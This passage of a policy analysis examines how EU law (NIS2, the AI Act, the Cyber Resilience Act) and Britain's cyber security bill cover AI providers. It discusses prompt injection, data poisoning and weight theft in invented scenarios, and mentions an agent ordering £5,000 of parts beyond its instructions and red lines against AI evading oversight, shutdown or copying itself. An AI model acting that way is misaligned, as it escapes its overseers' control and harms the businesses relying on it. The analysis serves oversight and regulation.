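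The provider may also be unaware of the damage. When an injection misleads an agent that a customer built, the provider may see only ordinary-looking text, while the customer has the record of what the agent did. If NIS2 does not cover the customer, there may be nobody who both knows of the damage and has a duty to report it. A flaw that nobody has exploited is a vulnerability rather than an incident. Microsoft, for example, knew of no customer attacked through EchoLeak, so it would apparently have had no incident to report under these rules. Duties to report flaws in products come from other EU law.

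### When the distributor's deadline starts

The general test applies to the distributor because the 2024 regulation does not cover electricity companies. In the invented poisoning, only one district's forecasts were wrong, so the actual harm was small. But the test also covers harm the incident was capable of causing. An intruder who controlled the server that collects the readings could have falsified those of many more districts and led planners to overload equipment, so the distributor should treat the incident as significant.

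The distributor does not have to report every odd forecast within a day. In the preamble to the 2024 regulation, the European Commission says that a company becomes aware of an incident once a prompt first assessment gives it "a reasonable degree of certainty" that a significant incident has occurred. This is a sensible guide for the distributor too. The first alarm showed only that the forecasts were wrong, which a faulty batch of meters could have explained. The investigators could be reasonably certain once they found the intruder's script on the server. If they found it at 10:00 on a Tuesday, the early warning was due by 10:00 on Wednesday and the fuller notification by 10:00 on Friday.

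A company could abuse this rule by investigating slowly. The requirement to assess suspicious events in good time limits that, but AI incidents can justify longer delays than most. An outage is obvious within minutes, whereas investigators may need to retrain a model before they can say whether poisoned data caused its errors. A company in doubt can send an early warning, which needs to contain very little, and correct it later.

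### Late national laws

NIS2 binds companies through national law, so the date that matters to an AI company is when its own state's law took effect. The law firm Mayer Brown (2024) reported that only a few states had finished their laws by the October 2024 deadline. The 2024 regulation took effect without national laws, but it only details the duties those laws impose. In a state without such a law, a cloud provider could have exact thresholds for reporting an incident but no national authority with the power to enforce them.

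Companies also need to read the national text because Article 5 lets states set stricter requirements than the directive's. The *NIS2 Applicability Self-Assessment* (2026), from the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, includes a map of each country's progress, dated May 2026. When the American company chooses where to appoint a representative, it is partly choosing between these national laws.

### What the January 2026 package would change

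The European Commission proposed changes to NIS2 on 20 January 2026, together with a new Cybersecurity Act. Two of the changes in its *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) would affect the invented AI companies.

One creates a class of "small mid-caps", companies that have outgrown the medium-sized class but have fewer than 750 employees and limited turnover or assets. Those in Annex I would normally become important entities. The Austrian company would be supervised more lightly, and its maximum fine would fall from €10 million to €7 million. Staff numbers are a poor measure of an AI company's importance, because a few hundred people can run a model on which thousands of businesses depend. States could still classify such a company as essential because of its role, but this would not happen automatically.

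The other change would require every essential or important entity that offers services in the EU but has no establishment there to appoint a representative. This would close the gap for an American developer that qualifies only as a research organisation.

The proposal would also let companies use a security certificate to show that they comply, and would stop states from adding technical requirements where the Commission had already set them. The Commission would write guidelines on what companies may ask their suppliers, because suppliers now receive many different questionnaires about the same matters. Standard questions could help a small customer get answers from a large AI provider. But if the questions left out training data and model updates, the provider might decline to answer anything further.

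The amendments are not aimed at AI companies. They extend NIS2 to providers of digital identity wallets, among others, but neither the amending articles nor the Commission's explanation adds a category for AI developers or providers. The explanation mentions AI as a tool that state-backed attackers use to expand and improve their attacks. It would remain unclear whether a hosted model is a cloud service.

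As of December 2026, the package still appears to be a proposal. The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must both agree to it, and states would then have 12 months to change their laws. A separate proposal, the Digital Omnibus, would let companies report incidents under several EU laws through a single entry point run by ENISA. The Council agreed on its position on those reporting rules on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026).

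Article 40 requires the Commission to review NIS2 by 17 October 2027, which is another opportunity to settle whether the directive covers AI companies. The Commission must assess in particular whether the listed sectors and company sizes are still right, and propose new legislation if necessary.

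## What the AI Act, the Cyber Resilience Act and frontier-AI laws already require

An AI company that NIS2 does not cover may still have security duties under laws that apply to particular uses of AI, to the largest models or to software products in general. Extending the NIS rules to such companies would add only the duties those laws leave out.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is the broadest of these laws. It covers any company that places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is established, as the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Having no European office might exempt an American developer from NIS2, but it would not exempt the developer from the AI Act.

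### Article 15 and high-risk systems

The AI Act places its strictest design duties on high-risk systems. Some of these are safety components of regulated products, such as lifts. Others are used for purposes the Act lists, such as screening job applicants or keeping an electricity supply safe.

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. The European Commission's *Article 15* page lists data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples and breaches of confidentiality among the attacks to guard against. The article does not name prompt injection, but an authority would probably treat it as covered, because an instruction hidden in an email is an input designed to cause a model to make a mistake.

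Article 15 of the AI Act sets no maximum attack success rate, and a company has to justify the level it chooses. The company also has to plan for accidental failures. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that a model's outputs can change unexpectedly because of an attack or for innocent reasons, such as a shift in the data. Article 15 covers attacks under cybersecurity and other errors under robustness, but a company often can't tell at first which it is facing. The distributor, for example, needed an investigation to rule out faulty meters before it could say that someone had tampered with the readings.

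Whether Article 15 covers the distributor's own systems depends partly on the definition of "safety component". The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus on AI, narrowed that definition in July 2026. A system used only for purposes such as efficiency or convenience no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A forecast that is too low could lead planners to overload equipment, so if an overload could injure someone, the forecasting model is probably high-risk even though it looks like an efficiency tool. The distributor would then have a provider's full duties, because the AI Act counts a company that builds a system for its own use as a provider.

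The distributor has a better case for keeping its maintenance agent out of the high-risk class. An engineer approves every order to disconnect equipment, and crews test whether the equipment is safe to touch, so a failure of the agent alone should not endanger anyone. Removing those checks would weaken the distributor's legal position as well as its security.

Article 25 of the AI Act requires a company that builds a high-risk system on someone else's model and the model's supplier to agree in writing on what information, technical access and help the supplier will give. The omnibus added fines for breaking this rule, which should help small customers that could not have negotiated such terms themselves.

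### The dates after the digital omnibus

Most duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The omnibus, which took effect on 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems with a listed use and to 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. The European Union attributed the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

Systems already in use on the relevant date do not have to comply until their design changes significantly. One lawfully sold unit exempts later units of the same design. If the distributor put its forecasting model into service in November 2027, Article 15 might not apply to it for years, because routine retraining the company had planned probably would not count as a significant change. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

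### The draft standard, prEN 18282

Article 15 leaves the technical detail to standards, and the draft European standard prEN 18282 is meant to supply it for cybersecurity. Once the standards bodies have adopted the standard and the Commission has cited it in the EU's Official Journal, authorities will presume that a company following it meets the requirements it covers.

As of December 2026, prEN 18282 still appears to be a draft, so following it does not yet bring that benefit, and neither does following ETSI's finished standard, EN 304 223. The omnibus set fixed dates that do not depend on the standard being ready. If prEN 18282 is late again, each company will have to prove in its own way that its security is appropriate, and authorities in different countries may accept different evidence.

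### Article 55 and the largest models

A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, and other companies can build products on it. Article 55 of the AI Act adds duties for models with "systemic risk", broadly those at least as capable as the most advanced models. The Act presumes a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

A common estimate of training operations is six times the number of weights times the number of tokens. For the largest model in the 250-document poisoning experiment, that gives

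6 × (13 × 10⁹) × (260 × 10⁹) ≈ 2 × 10²²

which is about 500 times below the threshold. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice on these duties assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would be covered. They warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years.

Article 55 requires the provider of such a model to test it, including with simulated attacks, and to reduce its systemic risks. The provider must also report serious incidents and adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), these duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission could begin enforcing them a year later. The omnibus did not postpone them.

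### The code's security chapter

Companies can show that they comply by following the voluntary code of practice, whose security rules are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, published in July 2025. Each company that follows the code must state which attackers it aims to stop, including at least insiders and outside attackers who do not work for a state. RAND's third security level, SL3, has roughly the same aim. The code suggests RAND's report as one guide for judging the result, but does not require a particular level.

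The required measures are more specific than Article 55. A company must keep a register of every device that stores its unreleased weights, encrypt the weights in storage and in transit, and check at least every six months who has access to them. It must also vet staff who have access, run models in sandboxes so that they cannot copy themselves out, and check training data for signs of tampering. A company may replace any of these with another measure that achieves the same objective, but must explain its choice to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

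The check on training data is the weakest of these. The code doesn't specify how thorough it should be, and a few hundred poisoned documents among billions could pass most checks.

A model is exempt from the security measures if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. This makes sense if the goal is to prevent theft, since a thief would gain little, but less sense if the goal is to protect customers. An intruder who planted a backdoor in an exempt model could harm every business that used it, even if better models were available elsewhere. More models also become exempt as downloadable models improve.

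### Incident reports under the AI Act

Article 55 requires reports of serious incidents "without undue delay", in the words quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, but gives no number of days. The code does:

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days |
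| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the company learns that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion is enough to require a report. The company must submit its final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

The AI Act defines a serious incident by the harm that follows, such as a death or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, and does not list theft of model weights. The code requires its signatories to report such a theft, but a company that has not signed could argue that it need not.

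Article 73 sets a separate reporting duty for providers of high-risk systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025) announced draft guidance on this duty and gave August 2026 as its expected start date. The omnibus did not change that date, but it postponed the rules that decide which systems are high-risk, so the duty probably won't apply to any system before December 2027.

According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the draft guidance also covers overlaps between Article 73 and other EU reporting duties. If a system has a listed use and its provider already reports under an equivalent EU law, Article 73 requires a report only for breaches of fundamental rights. The distributor would probably qualify for this narrower duty, because it already reports under NIS2.

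### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act comes closest to making security by design compulsory for software makers. It covers hardware and software products that connect to a device or network. Makers must base the design on a risk assessment, choose secure default settings and supply security updates, normally for at least five years. These duties start on 11 December 2027, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. The duty to report exploited flaws and severe incidents began on 11 September 2026.

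Under the Cyber Resilience Act, an AI program that a customer installs is a product like any other. If it is also a high-risk system and meets that Act's requirements, it can count as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act, as long as the maker's declaration of conformity covers that part. The maker must still show separately that the system is accurate and robust. It is less clear whether a file of weights is a product on its own, because the Cyber Resilience Act defines software as computer code.

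The Act also bars makers from selling products with known exploitable vulnerabilities. This is awkward for makers of language models, since specialists know that all such models are open to prompt injection. How the rule applies depends on the product's risk assessment, so a maker could probably comply by limiting what a successful injection can do. A maker that gave an agent wide powers and relied on a filter to stop injections would find it harder to show that it complied.

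It is harder to tell whether the Cyber Resilience Act covers hosted models. Addleshaw Goddard reports that under the Commission's final guidance of July 2026, software that runs remotely and that customers only access is not a product. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), remote processing counts as part of a product if the maker designed it, or had it designed under its responsibility, and the product could not perform one of its functions without it.

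Whether the Cyber Resilience Act covers a hosted AI model depends on how customers reach it. If an AI laboratory sells a desktop app that sends every question to the laboratory's own hosted model, the Act covers both, because the app is useless without the model. If a business calls the same model from its own programs, the Act does not cover that service. If a software firm sells an app that uses the laboratory's model, the model is probably not part of the firm's product, because the firm did not design it, though the firm should include it in its risk assessment.

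ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) explains the reporting duty. A maker must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that a malicious actor has exploited a flaw in its product, or that a severe incident has affected the product's security. A fuller notification is due within 72 hours. The final report on an incident is due a month after that notification, and the final report on a flaw is due 14 days after a fix or other mitigation becomes available. Prompt injection may never have a complete fix, but a new filter would probably count as a mitigation and start the 14 days.

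The reporting duty covers products already on the market. It excludes flaws that only researchers have exploited with permission, so a maker that found another flaw like EchoLeak before any criminal did would not have to report it.

### Finance and the American states

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial companies since January 2025. They must manage the risks from their technology suppliers, include certain security terms in contracts and report major incidents. European financial authorities can also designate a supplier as critical and oversee it directly. The provider of a hosted model that many banks rely on could qualify, whatever the model's size or capabilities, but DORA does not cover hospitals that rely on the same model.

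California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased model weights, but the law does not set a level of security they must meet. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has written a framework that combines clauses from SB 53 and the EU code, which suggests that one document could largely satisfy both.

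New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach, with a shorter reporting deadline. The governor signed it in December 2025, and it is due to take effect in January 2027.

### One theft under six laws

Suppose a large AI provider finds at 10:00 on a Monday that an intruder has copied the weights of its best model. The provider trained the model with more than 10²⁶ operations, keeps the weights secret and hosts the model for businesses in Europe and America, including a bank. It also sells a desktop app that depends on the model, and it has signed the EU code. The service never stopped, and nobody has been hurt.

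| Law | Who must act on security | Who must report the theft | By when | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | The provider, if it is a cloud service | The provider | 24 hours, 72 hours, then a final report a month later | National response team or authority |
| AI Act, Article 55 and the code | The provider, as the model's developer | The provider, because it signed the code; unclear for a company that had not | 5 days | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
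| AI Act, Articles 15 and 73 | Makers of high-risk systems built on the model, from December 2027 | Those makers, if the theft leads to serious harm | 15 days, or sooner in the gravest cases | National market surveillance authority |
| Cyber Resilience Act | The provider, as maker of the app, from December 2027 | The provider, if the theft affected the app's security | 24 hours, 72 hours, then a final report | National response team and ENISA, through one platform |
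| DORA | The bank, by managing its supplier | The bank, if it suffers a major incident itself | 4 hours after classing it as major, and within 24 hours of noticing it | Its financial supervisor |
| SB 53 | The provider, by publishing and following its framework | The provider, only if the theft results in death or injury | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | California's Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority in an emergency |
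| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The provider, much as in California | Probably as in California | 72 hours | New York's Department of Financial Services |

How the Cyber Resilience Act applies may depend on which server the intruder reached. The servers that process the app's requests are part of the product, but a separate research network probably is not. The provider may need days to find out where the copy came from, but its first deadline under the Act could fall within 24 hours.

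### Duplicate reports

The provider could have to file three reports in the EU on the same theft. NIS2 would require an early warning by 10:00 on Tuesday. If the app is affected, a second report would be due at the same time through ENISA's platform. The code would also require a report to the AI Office by Saturday. Addleshaw Goddard points out that many makers covered by the Cyber Resilience Act are also essential or important entities under NIS2, so this overlap will be common.

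The forms also differ. Under NIS2, the company must say whether it suspects a malicious act. The Cyber Resilience Act requires it to list the countries where the product is available, and the code requires it to describe the chain of events that led to the incident. The same national team might receive two of the reports but not the third. The single entry point proposed in the EU's other Digital Omnibus would reduce the paperwork for some EU laws but would not by itself make the definitions match.

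### What the laws leave out

The six laws in the table would not require providers to report every theft of model weights. If a provider had not signed the code, sold no app and did not count as a cloud service, none of the laws would clearly require it to tell anyone on the day of the theft. The American laws would apply only after someone had died or been injured, and by then the thief might have had the weights for months.

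Customers may also learn of a model's theft too late. NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act require companies to warn affected users in some cases, but reports under the code go to authorities. If the distributor's maintenance agent ran on the stolen model, the distributor would want to know at once, because the thief could test hidden instructions on the copy until one worked.

Another gap concerns widely used models with ordinary capabilities. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations would fall below the AI Act's threshold even if hundreds of hospitals used it to summarise patients' notes. The Commission can designate models below the threshold and may consider how many businesses use them, but the added duties would still concern systemic risks rather than keeping the service running.

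If the provider's model were unavailable for eight hours, the code of practice would probably not require a report, because the disruption would be reversible. The bank might have to report the outage to its supervisor, and the Cyber Resilience Act might apply to the desktop app. Where businesses call the model from their own programs, only NIS2 would clearly require the provider to report, and only if the provider counted as a cloud service. Article 15 of the AI Act mentions backup plans as one way to make a high-risk system robust, but Article 55 doesn't require providers to keep the underlying model available or to restore it within a set time.

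## How Britain's Parliament has dealt with AI in its cyber security bill

Britain's Parliament has debated whether network security law should cover AI companies. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in the House of Commons on 12 November 2025, widens the NIS Regulations of 2018. MPs and peers proposed several ways for the bill to cover AI. Ministers turned down the early proposals, but in October 2026 they added a clause of their own about losing oversight or control of an AI agent.

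### Whom the bill covers

The 2018 Regulations cover operators of essential services, such as electricity distributors and hospitals, along with online marketplaces, search engines and cloud services. The bill adds several kinds of organisation. According to Westminster Brief, the minister told the Lords at second reading in July 2026 that the bill includes data centres because patient records and financial systems depend on them, and managed service providers because their deep access to customers' systems makes them attractive to attackers. *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, a guide by the law firm Travers Smith, describes two further additions, critical suppliers and "load controllers" that manage the flow of electricity to smart appliances.

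The table gives the main conditions in the bill as introduced, with an AI business that each category might reach.

| Category | Main condition | AI business it might reach |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre | IT equipment rated at 1 megawatt or more, or 10 if the centre serves only its owner | A laboratory that trains models in its own large British data centre |
| Managed service provider | Medium or large, with continuing access to customers' systems | A firm that runs an AI agent inside a hospital's network |
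| Load controller | Control of at least 300 megawatts | A company whose model decides when electric cars charge |
| Critical supplier | A regulator has designated it | The provider of a model that an essential service can't work without |
| Digital service (already covered) | A medium or large marketplace, search engine or cloud service | Possibly the provider of a hosted model |

The data centre rule goes further than NIS2, which leaves out data centres that a company runs for its own use. But the rule protects the building and its networks, and many of the models that British companies use run in other countries.

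A regulator can designate a company as a critical supplier if it directly supplies a regulated organisation and a failure of its systems could disrupt an essential service, and if that disruption is likely to have a significant impact on the economy or daily life. According to Travers Smith, the government's examples include companies that supply diagnostic tests to the NHS. Synnovis fits that description well. The case is weaker for the company that provides the electricity distributor's maintenance agent, because staff could write work orders themselves if the agent stopped. Regulators that wanted to designate the same provider would have to coordinate.

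None of these categories mentions AI. According to a government answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, the bill "does not specifically bring large language models or AI companies into scope". Organisations the bill covers must manage the risks of the AI they use. The distributor would therefore have to limit what its agent can do, while the agent's provider might have no duties under the bill. The word "specifically" leaves open whether a hosted model counts as a cloud service, which is also unclear under NIS2.

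Ministers could bring AI services under the law later without another act of Parliament, because clause 24 lets them use regulations to name further activities as essential. Peers tried to use the same clause to add food retailers, the space sector and services for political parties.

### Reports of machine-learning failures

The first AI proposals concerned what organisations must report. In February 2026, a Commons committee considered amendments by the MP Iqbal Mohamed about "autonomous or adaptive systems based on machine learning". If such a system was associated with an incident, the organisation would have had to describe the system and its involvement, and state whether the system had failed in a way not previously seen in that sector, even if someone had prevented the harm. The national incident response team would then have had 72 hours to share technical information with the AI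 Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models.

According to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* (2026), Ben Spencer, the Conservative shadow minister, moved the amendments without having discussed them with Mohamed. Spencer thought their main purpose was to collect evidence of how AI contributes to cyberattacks, and he spoke about hackers who use language models to probe systems. But the wording applied at least as much to AI systems that go wrong inside a hospital or power company, whether or not anyone has attacked them. The two problems need different evidence, because a hospital can describe how its own model failed but may never learn whether an intruder used a chatbot.

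Kanishka Narayan, the minister responsible, replied that the bill did not single out any risk factor for reporting, and that naming AI would give "undue priority" to one source of risk. He called the bill "technology-agnostic" and said the government dealt with AI risks mainly where people use the technology. Spencer withdrew the amendment.

Narayan's reply is a good argument against separate security duties for each technology. It is less convincing against an extra question on a form, which would not oblige a regulator to treat AI as more important than anything else. A more practical objection is that a company can't easily tell whether a failure is new to its sector, because it doesn't see its competitors' reports. A regulator that received the details of each system could compare failures across companies.

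The Commons finished with the bill on 16 June without adding the AI reporting rules. That day MPs also voted 255 to 77 against requiring a strategy on the country's reliance on foreign technology (Vaz, 2026, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*). The same concern came up again in the Lords debate over foreign AI models.

### "An AI product or service"

In the Lords, Baroness Kidron proposed adding "an AI product or service" to the list of digital services. This was a probing amendment, meant mainly to make the government explain its position. Kidron explained in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) that she wanted to find out whether the definition included large language models and chatbots. By 26 August Lord Clement-Jones had added his name, and UK Parliament's list for that day has a reworded version about generative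 models and AI agents.

If the Lords had adopted the original wording, providers of AI services would have had to manage risks to their systems and report incidents, as cloud providers do. This would have closed the gap for hosted models that many organisations use but that may not be cloud services. The wording was also very broad, because a spam filter is an AI product, and so is the distributor's forecasting model if another company sells it. The word "product" also causes difficulty because the NIS rules protect the systems that keep a service running, and a company that only publishes a model's weights has no such service.

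The minister refused the change in Grand Committee, which considered the bill in early September. A Grand Committee doesn't hold votes, so a single objection blocks an amendment. Its supporters must bring it back at a later stage if they want the House to decide. The refusal matched the government's answer that the bill regulates organisations that use AI but not AI companies specifically.

Other amendments would have changed which AI companies the bill covered. Small companies are normally exempt from the rules on digital services. Kidron wanted a small company to lose this exemption if the Information Commission, which regulates these services, or the AI Security Institute found that it posed a risk out of proportion to its size. This test would suit AI better than one based on staff numbers. She proposed a similar rule for data centres, which would have let the communications regulator,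 Ofcom, include a small data centre that essential services relied on.

Lord Birt wanted the bill to cover software and digital platforms, including companies that create software for distribution. That might have covered some developers whose AI models customers download, but it would also have covered much of the software industry, for which the government has only a voluntary security code.

Clement-Jones, who supported wider coverage of AI, wanted a narrower definition of managed services. His amendment would have excluded consultants, help desks and software support unless they had privileged access, meaning the power to change settings, install software or act as an administrator on a customer's systems. This distinction is useful for AI agents because it would exclude a company whose agent only answers employees' questions but could cover one whose agent updates the customer's servers.

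### Red lines and approval before release

Kidron's most demanding proposal, in UK Parliament's list of 21 August, would have covered AI products and services that count as digital services under the NIS Regulations. Before releasing a product in Britain, each provider would have had to show that the product was "not capable" of crossing certain red lines and get the AI Security Institute's approval.

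The red lines included an AI system evading human oversight or shutdown, copying itself without permission in ways that threaten data, and substantially speeding up sophisticated attacks on critical infrastructure. Others covered manipulating whole populations and helping with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Kidron described the list as a minimum for certain frontier products and linked it to an international campaign for AI red lines.

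No current test could prove that a large language model lacks all these capabilities, because repeated failed attempts only put an upper limit on the success rate of the attacks tried. The Institute would therefore have had to refuse almost every capable model or accept a weaker standard than the amendment's wording requires. Some red lines refer to a "given level of confidence", but the amendment does not set that level.

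The proposal also depended on Kidron's other amendment. Without it, the red lines would have applied only to AI products that already counted as digital services under the Regulations, for example as cloud services or search engines. A widely used model outside those categories would have needed no approval.

Compulsory approval would also have changed the Institute's role. Narayan said in October that the government had been working with the laboratories and the US government to keep the Institute's pre-release access to the most powerful models. Compulsory approval would have given that access a legal basis, but it would have made a research body responsible for deciding which products British companies could buy.

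### The power to order a shutdown

Clement-Jones proposed what he called "last-resort" powers, which Kidron also supported. Regulations could have allowed the Secretary of State to order the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system available to many people or to essential services. The minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that:

- someone or something had compromised the security or operation of relevant network and information systems
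- an AI system had caused or contributed to the compromise
- the compromise posed a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security or severe harm to human life

The amendment covered both deliberate attacks and AI systems acting on their own. If an AI agent used by many electricity companies began disconnecting customers, ministers could have stopped it without first finding out whether an attacker was responsible. But the power would not have applied to a model that only looked dangerous in a laboratory test, because some system had to be compromised first.

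Much of the amendment dealt with preparing for a shutdown. AI providers and data centre operators would have had to install shutdown equipment, keep a secure channel open to the government and hold regular exercises. Failing to do so would have been a crime punishable by up to two years in prison. After a shutdown, the company would have had to report on the incident and prevent a repeat before resuming operations.

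The minister would also have had to report to Parliament within seven days of an order. If the government used its further powers to close premises or turn off systems itself, the company could have asked the High Court to cancel the requirements or award compensation.

The amendment placed these duties on AI providers and data centres but did not require their customers to prepare. If hospitals had come to depend on a model, switching it off could have disrupted the services the order was meant to protect. The distributor avoids this problem by keeping a simple backup forecast that its planners practise using. A shutdown power would be much safer if every essential service had a comparable backup.

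Location also limits what a shutdown order can do. British officials could enter a data centre in Slough, but they would need the provider's cooperation to shut down a model running in Texas. Nobody could switch off every copy of a model whose weights were public. Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, reported the related criticism that British firms also need to rely less on foreign technology.

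Howse (2026) reported on 4 September, in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*, that ministers were exploring a different power, which would restrict access to AI systems that posed serious national security risks. Blocking British access to a foreign model would be easier than shutting the model down, but it would not affect copies already in use. The measures that Narayan announced in October included no power to restrict access or order a shutdown.

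### The October change of position

On 12 October, Narayan, by then Minister for Artificial Intelligence, told MPs that the government was considering how to strengthen the bill. In his written statement, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), he said that AI agents are working with less human oversight, which increases the risk of serious incidents in which they go beyond their instructions. He wanted the law to help people understand and protect against AI-related cyber risks and "loss of control risks".

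Narayan said the bill could, for example, help identify and report near misses, reduce AI-driven risks that run across organisations, and make sure people understood AI incidents well enough to share the lessons. The first and last closely resemble the amendments he had declined in February, which covered prevented failures and would have sent technical details to the AI Security Institute.

The other example is a weakness in how Britain enforces the rules. Each sector has its own regulator, so if hospitals and electricity companies used the same faulty model, they would report problems to different authorities. Clement-Jones had proposed replacing these regulators with a single Office for Cyber Resilience, which could have spotted a shared fault more easily. The office would still have needed specialists in every sector, and his amendment would have required the government to explain how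 it would keep them before the change took effect.

Near misses are difficult to define. The bill's general definition of an incident includes events "capable of having" an adverse effect, but Baroness Neville-Jones said the later rules on notification depend on what is likely. She wanted the definition to use "likely" too. For data centres, the bill included incidents that "could have had" a significant impact, and she proposed deleting those words.

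Suppose the distributor's agent drafts 20 disconnection orders a day, 1% of them are dangerously wrong, and an engineer catches every error. That is about 73 near misses a year from one agent at one company. If distributors had to report each one separately, a regulator could soon have thousands of similar reports. A quarterly count, with full details only when the cause is new or unexplained, would be more useful.

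The statement also announced plans for how government should respond when AI agents cause serious harm. The NCSC and the AI Security Institute are helping to prepare these plans. That work can begin without the bill, but investigators may need legal powers to get evidence from an unwilling company.

### What the agent clause allows

The government tabled its own amendment on the loss of oversight or control of an AI agent on 19 October, and the Lords agreed to the clause on 26 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the clause aims to help the government understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Regulations and a consultation with industry are to follow.

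Elle Smith made the most detailed public criticism in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026), published on the website UnHerd two days before the Lords' decision. She wrote that the clause would leave the government largely free to decide when to inspect an AI company, test its systems or make a developer run its own tests. Companies that did not comply could face sanctions.

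These powers to inspect and test could produce evidence that no customer could supply under an ordinary reporting duty. The distributor would report what its agent did, but only the provider could say whether it had changed the model the night before. An investigator who wanted to repeat the failure would also need the same version of the model, which the provider might already have replaced. A requirement for developers to test their models could go further, because it might apply before anything had gone wrong.

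Smith argued that the clause could reach AI developers anywhere in the world through the rules on critical suppliers. If an energy company or data centre used a model, both the model and its developer might come within the bill's scope. That is plausible for a hosted model, because the provider supplies the energy company directly and an outage would affect the company at once. It is less plausible for a downloaded model, whose developer would not fit the existing test for critical suppliers well. The developer may have no contract with the energy company, and the company's copy would keep working even if all the developer's computers failed.

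A developer would not automatically become a critical supplier because an organisation uses its model. A regulator would first have to decide that a failure could cause serious disruption. If an energy company used a chatbot only to edit press releases, the chatbot's developer would not meet that test.

Much also depends on what counts as losing control of an agent. In the earlier example, the distributor's agent ordered £5,000 of parts when someone had asked it only to draft an inspection. This is a loss of control if the term covers every action beyond an agent's instructions, and such events will then be common. If the term covers only agents that people can't stop, the order doesn't count, because the distributor could cancel it and remove the agent's permission to buy. A definition based on possible harm to an essential service would fit the purpose of the NIS rules better than either.

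### Objections to the clause

Smith's main objections were that the discretion was too broad, that the clause came too late for proper scrutiny, and that it could make foreign developers less willing to offer their models in Britain.

The objection to its breadth is strong, because when Parliament leaves the details of a wide power to regulations, MPs and peers can normally accept or reject those regulations but not amend them. Peers had already objected to other delegated powers in the bill. In the UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to Be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026), Clement-Jones proposed removing ministers' power to change the consultation and scrutiny rules for codes of practice, in response to a Lords committee that examines delegated powers. He also proposed requiring ministers to consult the public for at least eight weeks before making certain regulations.

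The government's promise to consult industry only partly answers the problem, because consultation can improve a definition of an AI agent but can't narrow the power that the act gives to later ministers. Leaving technical details to regulations makes some sense, since agents are changing quickly and an act is slow to amend. That argument doesn't apply to basic limits, such as whether investigators may examine a company before an incident.

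Smith expected the Lords' debate on 26 October to be the only real chance to examine the clause, though MPs got another chance when they considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November. But the clause had missed the Commons committee in February, where members could have gone through it line by line, and Narayan's statement gave MPs only six weeks' notice that changes were coming.

The third objection rests on Britain's dependence on American and Chinese models. Smith cited research by GovAI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain, and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. The figures show that British customers sometimes wait longer, but they predate the clause and so don't measure its effect. They also combine delayed models with ones that never arrived, although a missing model would matter far more to a customer than a late one.

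Delays could weaken security as well as business. Smith pointed to a flaw that someone had found with OpenAI's tools in PHP, a programming language used by a large share of websites. Narayan said that two government pilot programmes had used frontier AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities across 18 departments, which supports the general point that AI can help defenders. If the regulations made developers hold back their best models, British defenders would lose some of that help, while attackers abroad could still use the models.

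The NIS rules already apply to some companies abroad. Foreign cloud providers that serve British customers must appoint a representative in the country, and NIS2 has a similar rule. A law that covered only British developers would miss nearly all the leading models; Smith herself noted that Britain has no developer of general-purpose models. The harder problem is enforcing the law against a company with no British staff or property. The government's main leverage may be the company's wish to keep selling to British customers.

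### The final stages

Some peers thought the bill was still too weak. Martin (2026), in *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*, reported that on 16 November the Lords' National Resilience Committee urged ministers to widen the scope of cyber security regulation and give regulators enough resources to enforce it. Resources matter particularly for AI, because a regulator with the legal power to inspect a model gains little from it without people who know how to test one, and AI laboratories compete for the same specialists.

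The bill would also make technology providers tell customers about more of their significant incidents, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). If the bill covered the provider of the distributor's agent, a warning would let the distributor suspend the agent's permissions before investigators had found the cause. Otherwise, the distributor would still have to rely on its contract.

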